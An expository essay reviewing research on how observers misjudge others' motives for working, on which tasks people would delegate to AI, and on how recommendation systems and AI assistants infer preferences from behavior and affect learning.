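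People show this bias even toward those they know well. In the fourth study, Heath surveyed representatives and managers who worked together every day at a Citibank call center. The representatives thought that even a friend on their own team cared more about outside rewards than they themselves did. Managers saw an employee whom they had picked out as caring about the work itself as much like themselves, but they still overestimated how much that employee cared about outside rewards.

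It is less clear that the students were wrong about what workers really wanted, because Heath compared their predictions with what workers said, and a representative may say she values learning more than she does. Heath answers that the students' task was to predict what people would say, so they should have allowed for such exaggeration. The students therefore did the task badly, but the workers' answers may still have been untrue.

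Heath's categories also differ from the distinction between enjoyment and drudgery. He counts developing skills as intrinsic because outsiders can't easily verify it, but a new skill is also a later payoff, so a representative who ranks skills first might still dread the phone calls. The studies are therefore better evidence that people misjudge which payoffs matter to others than that they misjudge how much others enjoy their work.

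Older experiments found the opposite error. In a 1967 study, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read a student's essay in favor of Fidel Castro. Readers tended to think the student agreed with the essay even when they knew he hadn't chosen his position. Heath suggests that observers overlook outside reasons when these are subtle, as they usually are in the laboratory, but notice wages because they are conspicuous. Workers, meanwhile, get used to their wages and stop noticing them.

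If Heath is right, the mistake an observer makes depends on how visible the payoff is. She may overlook a bookkeeper's enjoyment because she knows about the salary. But if she sees a student reading every evening and doesn't know he has an exam, she may conclude that he loves to read.

### When one motive counts against another

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they can see another that would also explain it. He called this the discounting principle. For example, someone who learns that a bookkeeper badly needs money will be less confident that she likes bookkeeping.

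Whether this is sound depends on how the two motives are related. Suppose half of all people like bookkeeping and half need the money. In the first, third and fourth rows below, anyone with at least one of the motives does the work. In the second, only people with both do, perhaps because the job pays too little to attract anyone who dislikes it.

| How the motives are related | Probability that a bookkeeper likes the work | The same, once we know that she needs the money |
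|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, and either is enough | 67% | 50% |
| Unrelated, and both are necessary | 100% | 100% |
| Usually found together (40% of people have both, 40% neither) | 83% | 80% |
| Rarely found together (10% have both, 10% neither) | 56% | 20% |

Discounting is sound in the first row. The probability falls from 67% to 50% because her need for money already explains why she works, so her working is no longer evidence that she likes the work. The share of all people who like bookkeeping is also 50%, so learning about the money removes a reason to think she likes it but gives no reason to think she dislikes it.

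Observers should not discount one motive because of the other when both are necessary, and should do so very little when the two usually occur together. The motives can easily coexist, as they do in the devoted teacher from the first section, who loves teaching and also likes the salary. The probability drops well below 50% only in the last row, where the motives tend to exclude each other. An observer who sees that a bookkeeper wants the money and concludes that she dislikes her work is assuming that most people fit the last row.

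### Candidates who mention pay

In 2017, a news site reported that a job applicant had asked a start-up about pay and benefits before her second interview. The hiring manager canceled the interview and told her the company wanted people with intrinsic motivation. A co-founder later apologized and invited her back.

Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa (2020), who describe the case in *Motivation Purity Bias*, tested how common the manager's reasoning is. In the first of their four studies, 256 business students wrote cover letters for a job. One group of readers rated how much interest each letter expressed in the work, or in its pay, benefits and lifestyle. Another group acted as hiring managers and judged what really motivated each candidate.

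Letter writers who expressed more interest in the pay and benefits also tended to express more interest in the work. Yet when two writers expressed equal interest in the work, the mock managers thought the one who said more about the rewards was less interested in the work, discounting one motive because of the other.

The other three studies varied what candidates said. In one, 302 people read interview transcripts. In another, 239 hiring managers who believed they were advising an actual company watched an actor play a candidate. In the third, 247 other managers read a transcript. Across all four studies, expressing more interest in the rewards lowered a candidate's perceived interest in the work by about a quarter of a point on the rating scale. The evidence from managers is weaker than the combined result, because the effect in both studies of managers was only marginally significant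 without statistical adjustments. Managers with more experience were no less biased.

The managers should have learned little from the candidates' remarks about pay and benefits. The job advertisements in these studies listed both, and nearly everyone who applies for a salaried job wants the salary. An observer who has already taken that into account has no reason to lower their estimate of a candidate's interest in the work further when the candidate mentions it.

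Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa also cite evidence that the two motives usually go together among workers. In one line of research, people who strive for status and better pay also tend to strive for accomplishment (a correlation of about 0.5). A review they cite reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.80 between interest in the work and the kinds of outside motivation that serve a person's own long-term goals. These correlations are based on self-reports, but they make the last row of the table unlikely to describe most workplaces.

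Management teaching may encourage the mistake. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa had some people read a textbook page on intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. They agreed more than others did that a candidate who cares about pay is less interested in the work. The bias ran mostly in one direction, since in three of the four studies candidates who expressed more interest in the work didn't seem any less interested in the pay.

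How often this bias keeps people from getting jobs is uncertain. According to a summary from Singapore Management University, managers who watched the candidate emphasize outside rewards were 23% less likely to recommend hiring him. That figure matches the study's estimate of how much his odds fell because he seemed less interested in the work. Across the four studies, mentioning rewards otherwise helped the candidate by about as much, although that benefit could be due to chance. The experiments are better evidence that managers misread candidates than that candidates who mention pay get fewer offers.

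### Long hours and passionate workers

Observers' guesses about motives also depend heavily on the kind of work. In *When your goals inspire my goals*, Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020) had 160 students in Graz, Austria, read about a student who planned either to work in a supermarket or to volunteer at a community center. When asked what she was trying to achieve, 84% of those who read about the supermarket mentioned earning money, compared with 9% of those who read about volunteering.

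The researchers also varied her hours. In some versions, she expected to work extra hours on evenings and weekends, and in others this was ruled out. Readers were slightly more confident that the supermarket worker wanted money when she expected extra hours, with an average score of 16.3 rather than 14.7 on a scale that ended at 18, but this difference could have been due to chance. For the volunteer, the extra hours lowered the score from 5.6 to 3.1.

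Readers therefore took the same evening and weekend work as evidence that a person wanted money in one job, but as evidence against it in the other. This fits the naïve utility calculus if readers first assume what a job is for and then take effort as a sign of how much the person wants that result. But the evidence for the second step is weak. In a follow-up with 380 people, the extra hours again had only a marginal effect on judgments of the supermarket worker, and in a third study with 300 people, hours did not affect how readers judged her goal.

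Readers also took other possible goals into account. In a pilot version that mentioned an upcoming vacation with friends, only 36% said the supermarket worker wanted to earn money. She presumably still needed money for the trip, but readers may have seen the vacation as her real goal.

Believing that someone loves her work can lead to a different kind of harm. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, report seven studies and a meta-analysis in which people found poor treatment of workers more legitimate if they thought the workers were passionate about their jobs. The treatment included unpaid extra work and demeaning tasks unrelated to the job.

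Some of this reasoning would make sense if the belief were true. Asking the keen bookkeeper to stay late seems to do her a favor, though the same request would hurt the reluctant one. But even the keen bookkeeper may enjoy her tenth hour less than her first, and loving bookkeeping gives her no reason to enjoy cleaning the office kitchen. Enjoying the work also doesn't make it fair to pay her less for it.

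The errors about pay and passion can therefore both hurt the same worker. A manager may decide that she doesn't care about the work if she asks about her salary, but if she convinces him that she does care, he may feel freer to give her extra unpaid work. So she has a reason to hide either motive from him.

### Language models as judges of motives

Language models learn from human writing but may not repeat these biases. Related tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models' errors can differ from people's, though no published study appears to have given models Heath's rankings or Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa's interviews.

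Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how five models and 867 people judged a physician who either reported a colleague's fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models largely agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the physician's character, but they rated his motives differently. On a six-point scale, they rated his self-interest 0.91 points lower than people did and his wish to help others 1.13 points higher.

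In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same tendency in four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also tested whether a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, represented motives more cynically internally than in its answers. They trained simple detectors on short texts that stated why somebody had acted, then used them to measure how strongly the model represented each motive just before it answered.

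Self-interest registered weakly inside the model and received a low rating, so there was no sign that the ratings left out a suspicion of selfish motives. Concern for others also registered weakly, but the model rated it high. An assistant's explanation of someone's motives may therefore be more flattering than its internal information supports.

This is the reverse of the extrinsic incentives bias, at least for an admirable act that brings no pay. It doesn't extend to everyone, because when the physician kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones. The physician is fictional, so his true motives can't be known and the comparison can't show whether people or models judge him better. If models are similarly generous about other good deeds, an assistant might think a volunteer works long evenings out of devotion when she is putting up with them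 to get a reference.

Other researchers have tested discounting directly, though with stories about weather, economics and society instead of motives. In each story, either of two independent causes can produce an effect. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) measured how much less likely one cause seemed when the other was present than when it was absent:

$$EA = P(C_1 \mid E, \text{no } C_2) - P(C_1 \mid E, C_2)$$

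In the first row of the bookkeeping table, a bookkeeper who doesn't need the money must like the work, while one who needs it has a 50% chance of liking it, so $EA$ is 0.5. The average $EA$ for 48 university students was only about 0.1. Most of the more than 20 models discounted much more strongly than the students did. In a related analysis, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found that 24 of 30 models discounted more than people did.

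The stories don't state how strong or common the causes are, so no single amount of discounting is correct. Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed for causes that the story didn't mention, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole explanation. Such models could be wrong about why a bookkeeper works if she neither likes the work nor needs the money but has promised to help her sister.

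People discounted too little in these puzzles, yet the hiring managers discounted when they had little reason to. The managers may have believed that people interested in pay are not interested in the work, whereas people solving the puzzles were told that the causes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's background knowledge can also change whether it treats two causes as independent. A model that has learned the managers' belief from business writing, and that also discounts more strongly than people do, could conclude that almost anyone who mentions her salary dislikes her job. Giving models the same cover letters that the mock managers read would test this.

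## Surveys of which tasks people would hand to AI

To judge whether a bookkeeper likes her work, an observer can ask her whether she would let a machine do it. This resembles offering her the finished accounts, except that the machine is usually hypothetical and she may wonder what would happen to her job. Since 2025, researchers have asked thousands of people versions of this question, mostly to find out where people would welcome AI.

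### Rating 844 tasks at work

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they had done. They first said how worried they would be about their jobs if an AI could do the whole task, and how much they enjoyed doing the task "without thinking about salary". Then they rated how much they would want the AI to do it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

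The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. But workers disagreed a lot about the same task. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. So the fact that someone is preparing a budget gives an assistant very little evidence about whether she wants to hand it off.

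Workers who answered 3 or higher could choose several reasons from a list. They said automation would free up time for higher-value work in 69% of these cases, called the task repetitive or tedious in 47%, expected better quality in 47%, and found the task stressful or draining in 26%. Only tedium and stress describe how the task feels. A bookkeeper who likes her ledgers but would rather advise clients could truthfully choose the reason about freeing up time.

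Workers were less eager to automate the tasks they enjoyed more, but the link was weak. Across tasks, the correlation between enjoyment and the wish to automate was −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in how tasks rank. Worry about job loss had nearly as large a correlation with the wish to automate, at −0.22. The question order may have strengthened both links, since workers had just thought about enjoyment and job loss when they rated their wish to automate.

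Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where the average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. Some of these workers welcomed help with tedious parts of their work but ruled out using AI to create content. Their refusal could reflect love of the craft, but one of them said they would never use AI to replace artists, which sounds more like concern for other people's livelihoods.

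### Trust and fulfillment in everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended the question beyond paid work. They described 45 uses of AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each of 289 US adults rated one randomly chosen use from each area. People wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task in 41% of the ratings, and little or none of it in 34%. They wanted no automation in 32% of the mental health ratings, compared with 10% of the travel ratings.

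The researchers then estimated how several attitudes were related to the wish to automate, holding the others constant.

| One point more, on a five-point scale | Change in wish to automate, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Odds of wanting more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 | multiplied by 3.03 |
| Expected financial savings | +0.07 | multiplied by 1.36 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 | multiplied by 0.80 |

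The odds come from a second analysis with fewer controls. In the first analysis, a person who was extremely worried about fulfillment wanted about 0.3 points less automation than one who wasn't worried at all. The difference between no trust and complete trust was 1.9 points. These are associations, and some people may have rated the agent as trustworthy because they were keen to hand over the task.

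Worry about fulfillment also differs from enjoyment. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they felt about doing tasks they had done before, and offered "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason for wanting little or no automation. Those answers would bear directly on whether people value the activity itself, but the paper doesn't report them.

People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. They asked for help or collaboration in about two thirds of their answers, asked the AI to carry out the task itself in about half, and asked for both in a quarter. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues interpret such answers as a preference for letting AI do much of the work while a person keeps the final say. People explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision in only 9%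 of the answers, although others may have taken this for granted. A person may also want to approve appointments without enjoying scheduling.

### Why people refuse

Suppose four bookkeepers refuse to let an AI do their work, and each places zero value on the hour it would free.

| Why she refuses | Activity value | Payoff if she does it | Payoff if the AI does it | Total if she does it | Total if the AI does it |
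|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the work | +2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| She expects the AI to make errors | −2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| She fears for her job | −2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| She is learning the trade | −2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Only the first bookkeeper values bookkeeping for itself. The other three dislike it as much as someone who would gladly hand it over. The second would hand it over if the accounts were guaranteed to be correct, and the third would if her wages were guaranteed. The trainee would still refuse, because the payoff she wants is her own skill.

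People give all these reasons when researchers let them explain. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 860 software developers at Microsoft about where they would limit AI's role and why. One developer didn't want AI to write code because that was "the part I enjoy". Others said that AI makes things up with complete confidence, that they couldn't delegate a final review that carried their name, or that engineers would lose their skills. Some wanted to keep mentoring new colleagues because relationships matter and the mentor learns too, and mentors would lose both even if an AI mentored the newcomers perfectly.

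Among the concerns workers volunteer, distrust of AI seems more common than fear of losing their jobs. In Shao and colleagues' recorded interviews, 28% of workers voiced worries or negative feelings about using AI. Of those, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared being replaced and 16% were concerned that it lacks human qualities. These groups make up about 13%, 6% and 5% of all the workers. Stanford HAI's news summary, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wrongly gives the larger figures as shares of everyone surveyed. The true share who fear losing their jobs may be higher, since Shao and colleagues note that workers with this worry may not answer candidly.

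Enjoyment is sometimes an implausible explanation for why people don't choose AI's help with a task. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 22 developers picked the parts of their job where they most wanted AI's help. They picked writing tests most often, and nobody picked managing permissions. It's more likely that they left it out because mistakes there could compromise security than because all 22 enjoy it.

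People may also hold on to a dull task because it makes them look busy or important. In the questionnaire for *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked workers whether giving up a task might reduce their influence or visibility.

### Why people agree

Willingness to delegate a task is better evidence that it is drudgery, because someone who would rather do the task than anything else has a reason to refuse. But people also agree to hand over work they don't dislike.

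One reason people want to hand over a task is that it seems pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate tasks on a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". One statement on the scale was that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, the wish to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. In terms of $V = a + \delta p$, this may reflect a small $p$ rather than a negative $a$. If nobody reads a report, the best help may be to stop producing it. But Ghia and colleagues caution that a task that feels pointless to the worker may still serve a purpose, such as legal compliance.

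Another reason is that the AI might do the job better. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people acted as managers who assigned projects to a human worker or an AI. They knew how accurate the worker and the AI would be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her alternative task. In the first experiment, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy, so an AI that was 10 points more accurate would usually get the project unless the worker's enjoyment was above about 35 on a scale that went up to 100. Dislike counted for somewhat more than liking. In the second experiment, the enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose to about six points when a project was labeled high-stakes.

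These managers were giving up an imaginary worker's enjoyment, and they might protect their own more carefully. Still, their choices suggest that people who accept an AI's help with important work may be giving up something they enjoy. Collins and colleagues also gave the choices to 21 language models, and 20 of them changed their answers more than people did between low and high stakes. Five never chose enjoyment over accuracy when the stakes were high. An assistant built on one of those five might take over a person's favorite task for a tiny gain in accuracy.

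People may also agree to hand a task to AI because they imagine help instead of replacement. In the Wheeler survey, learning and skill development had the fewest outright refusals, at 10%. One of the tasks in this area was studying a language, which nobody can delegate. One respondent wanted the AI to adapt to their level and track their progress, as a tutor would. Accepting this kind of help is no evidence that someone dislikes studying a language.

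### What people hand over in practice

In all these surveys, people said what they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use. The workers could still have been sincere, since some occupations employ few people and early chatbot users were not typical workers. But anyone relying on usage records would have missed most of these workers' wishes.

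Among the Microsoft developers, the more a task fitted a person's interests and professional identity, the less open they were to AI support with it, but the more they reported using AI for it. Both associations were small (−0.09 and +0.15 standard deviations). Choudhuri and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers protecting their ownership of such work while using AI to extend their skills. For example, a developer who loves programming might hand over the routine code and keep the interesting problem. In a log that recorded only "used AI for coding", that developer would look like someone who wants to avoid coding altogether.

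People can also hand work to AI without deliberately choosing to. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, all 125 creative workers among them wanted to keep control of their creative work, but many admitted that AI ended up making some of the creative decisions. Their stated wish may be a better guide to what they value than the decisions they left to AI.

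Even in a game, how people divide work with an AI depends on more than what they like. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 club players play chess with an AI partner. On each turn, one partner chose which type of piece to move and the other chose the move, and the player decided which role to take. Over more than 1,100 turns, players mostly kept the role they already had. In interviews, they said their choices depended on the AI's ability, the difficulty of each part and how much they wanted to influence the game. A player who leaves a move to the AI may simply think the AI will find a better one.

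The most detailed account of what people delegate comes from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was boring, easy to check or unimportant, and one said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude. Yet on average, they estimated that only 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. They also said that 27% of it would not have been done without Claude, so some of what they delegated was not a chore they had already been doing. These are estimates by employees of the company that sells Claude, but they don't support the idea that people delegate only what they dislike.

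Some of the engineers learned what they valued only after they had handed the work over. One had believed they loved writing code, but concluded, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Others missed parts of the work. One was sad to need colleagues less, and noticed that junior staff came with questions less often. That engineer might well have said yes if asked beforehand whether an AI should answer routine questions. Asking again a few months after the handover would catch such losses, provided the person can still take the task back.

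## What recommendation systems and AI assistants show in use

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, films or products that people see first, learn mostly from what people click, watch and buy. AI assistants increasingly draw on past conversations, email and photos as well. Few of these systems survey people about what they want. The companies that run them have long records, but mostly of behavior.

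### Predicting behavior without knowing the reason

Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, call this difficulty an inversion problem, which arises when a system's purpose depends on a mental state, such as liking something, but its data contain only behavior. They compare it to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. A submarine's crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water. A system that works from clicks needs a similar account of how people's wants lead them to click. More click data improves its predictions of clicks but doesn't supply that account.

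The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and keeps her kitchen stocked. She can't resist Doritos, so she used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them, because she always finishes them. It predicts what she will eat very well, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

Present bias can explain her behavior. Suppose a bag is worth +2 to her while she eats it and −5 afterwards, and she multiplies future payoffs by $\beta$ = 0.3. With the bag in front of her, eating is worth 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, so she eats, and the pantry records it. When she writes a shopping list a week ahead, the same bag is worth 0.3 × (2 − 5) = −0.9, so she leaves it off, but the pantry has no record of the list.

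In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) had 662 American Facebook users share their screens, recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed, and asked how much the person wanted to see each post by a friend. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher on average. The users' ratings showed no such preference. An audit of 200 users in India found a gap of 1.11 positions between posts by friends of the user's own religion and posts by other friends.

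The researchers also recorded the last ten posts that 104 of the American users had each liked or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 60% of these, compared with 51% of the first ten posts in the feed and 45% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see. On this measure, the feed's ranking fell between users' stated preferences and their behavior.

The researchers attribute the bias in Facebook's ranking of posts to quick reactions. People scroll through posts with little thought but choose friends more carefully, and Facebook's suggestions of new friends showed no detectable bias. The two algorithms may differ in other ways, though, and the researchers couldn't examine how either one works. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 981 people chose movies that strangers had recommended. People favored strangers of their own group by 3.1 percentage points when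 rushed and by 1.4 when they had plenty of time. In a second experiment with 753 white men, however, neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

Other evidence suggests that much of the behavior these systems record is impulsive. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from a randomized experiment that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the participants used Facebook 22% less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

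All of this is more about impulse than drudgery. Drudgery is unpleasant now and worthwhile later, the reverse of eating the Doritos. In both cases, developers who check only a system's predictions won't notice when it is wrong about what someone wants.

The remedy for impulse works less well for drudgery. Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms find out which actions people take deliberately and use these to correct for snap reactions. But people usually take on drudgery deliberately. A medical student opens an anatomy textbook deliberately, and she may read it to the end and take notes. A system that gave the most weight to deliberate behavior would be even more likely to infer that she loves anatomy, whether or not she does.

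### Golf photos and restaurant reservations

Google warns that its Gemini assistant can make this mistake when using Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other Google data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Another Google document, *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes using past restaurant reservations to understand what a user loves. If a saleswoman books dinners for clients, her reservations might mainly reflect the clients' tastes.

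A wrong inference can also affect later requests. According to MediaPost, a trade news site, Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes relies too heavily on one personal inference where it doesn't fit, which the company calls "tunnel vision". If the golfer's father asked for help planning a vacation, the mistake about golf could shape the whole trip.

Google warns of a possible error but does not say how often it occurs. No published study appears to have measured how often recommendation systems show people more of what they had to look at for work or study. The closest evidence comes from small research systems such as Tempo, which misclassified its developer's ethics paperwork as community engagement.

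The usual design of personalized assistants makes the error likely. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such assistants, explains that preferences users state directly are informative but rare, so developers often infer preferences from behavior. The survey sorts preferences by whether the user stated them and by whether they concern communication style or a topic. Neither division separates a topic someone likes from one she needs for her job.

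An assistant could make the same mistake when it learns a user's routine. Suppose it notices that a bookkeeper opens her ledgers at eight every evening and starts having them ready for her, but never mentions that her bank could send the figures automatically. She would use the ledgers every night, so the feature would look like a success. This is an everyday version of Steinhardt and Evans's missing shortcut, and no study appears to have looked for it in a deployed product.

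Companies could look for such errors in records they already have, by checking whether the medical student keeps reading about anatomy after her exam, or whether the father keeps visiting the golf course after his son gives up the game. If the student does keep reading, she may still not enjoy it, because she may have enrolled in another course that requires it.

### When AI takes over part of the work

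The opposite mistake, treating something a person enjoys as a chore, is hard to study because experimenters rarely find out beforehand who likes the task. Most measure how people feel on average after working with AI.

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants first did a task such as writing a work email, either alone or with a chatbot, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved the first piece of work but not the second. When people who had used it went back to working alone, their interest in the work fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

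Participants reported the drop after switching to a task without the chatbot, so the new task may have seemed dull by contrast, just as an unpaid task can seem worse after a paid one. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot had taken away the enjoyable part. Someone who already disliked writing might find the boredom afterwards acceptable in exchange for less writing.

People can also lose the feeling that the work is theirs. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people felt less ownership of text they published when AI had written it. In another study they cite, young professionals said that ChatGPT made their work feel like less of an accomplishment when it removed the challenge and the authorship. For Schwartz and Wrzesniewski's gardener, who wants to have grown the garden herself, this loss could outweigh the hours saved.

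In other studies, people given access to AI reported enjoying their work more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI rated their enjoyment at about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The students allowed to use AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT raised professionals' enjoyment of their tasks by 0.47 standard deviations.

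The students decided for themselves what to hand over, which may explain why they enjoyed the work more. A student who hates drafting could have AI do it, and one who likes drafting could ask for explanations and write every sentence herself. An assistant that chose for them would sometimes choose wrongly. No experiment appears to have tested this directly by taking the same task away from people who like it and people who don't.

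### Practicing with help and working without it

Researchers have much better evidence about work that benefits people only if they do it themselves. In the simplest design, people practice with or without AI, and then everyone takes a test without it.

In the best-known trial, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high school students in Turkey unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. These students did 48% better than a control group during practice but 17% worse on the exam, which they took without the AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of complete solutions largely removed the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as evidence that students learned more with the tutor than without AI.

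People can do worse on their own after only a few minutes of AI help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems, some with an assistant that already knew the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

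Part of that gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could meet this threshold by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, screened them with a test taken beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The researchers then divided participants by how they said they had used the assistant.

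| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't prove that copying answers caused the poorer results. But the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation.

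AI doesn't always reduce learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken the same day without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning to write proofs, AI raised homework scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

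How much students learn seems to depend more on how much of the work the AI does than on whether they use it. Among Contractor and Reyes's AI users, 9% had the AI do the work for them. Graders rated these students' essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the advantage disappeared in the essays they wrote alone a week later. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the tests. These groups are small and students chose their own approach, but experiments that assign the approach have had similar results. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some students away from simply collecting answers, and four of these raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

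Whether an assistant made a mistake by giving answers depends on what the person wanted. Liu and colleagues paid their participants the same amount regardless of how many fraction problems they solved, and none of them had asked to get better at fractions. If they wanted only the payment, the assistant saved them effort without taking away anything they valued. A student who wants to become an engineer, however, loses a skill she needs. The trials measure how much skill people give up, but an assistant still has to find out whether they want that skill.

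People who delegate a task may also lose a skill they weren't trying to practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. But a doctor who happily delegated part of the search might not have counted staying in practice as one of the payoffs of searching.

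### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from her final goals. The immediate desire is the outcome she wants from this exchange, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. The final goal is the objective behind it. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices.

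The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and notes that some people who ask for code want to learn to write it while others don't. This is the right distinction for the trainee bookkeeper, but the request alone may not show whether the person wants to learn.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidance for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend and prefer. Under the revision, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand,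 choose and act for themselves. The Spec includes a commitment, which OpenAI has described separately, to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site.

Good principles don't settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. A student who asks for a finished essay at midnight is a difficult case because she may be avoiding work she needs to do, or she may already know the material and need only the formatted page.

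Some products let students choose between guidance and direct answers. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, guides students with questions and hints instead of answering at once, and students can turn it on or off. Students who turn it on show that they want to learn, so the assistant doesn't have to infer this from their other behavior. But students with present bias may turn it off when they most need it.

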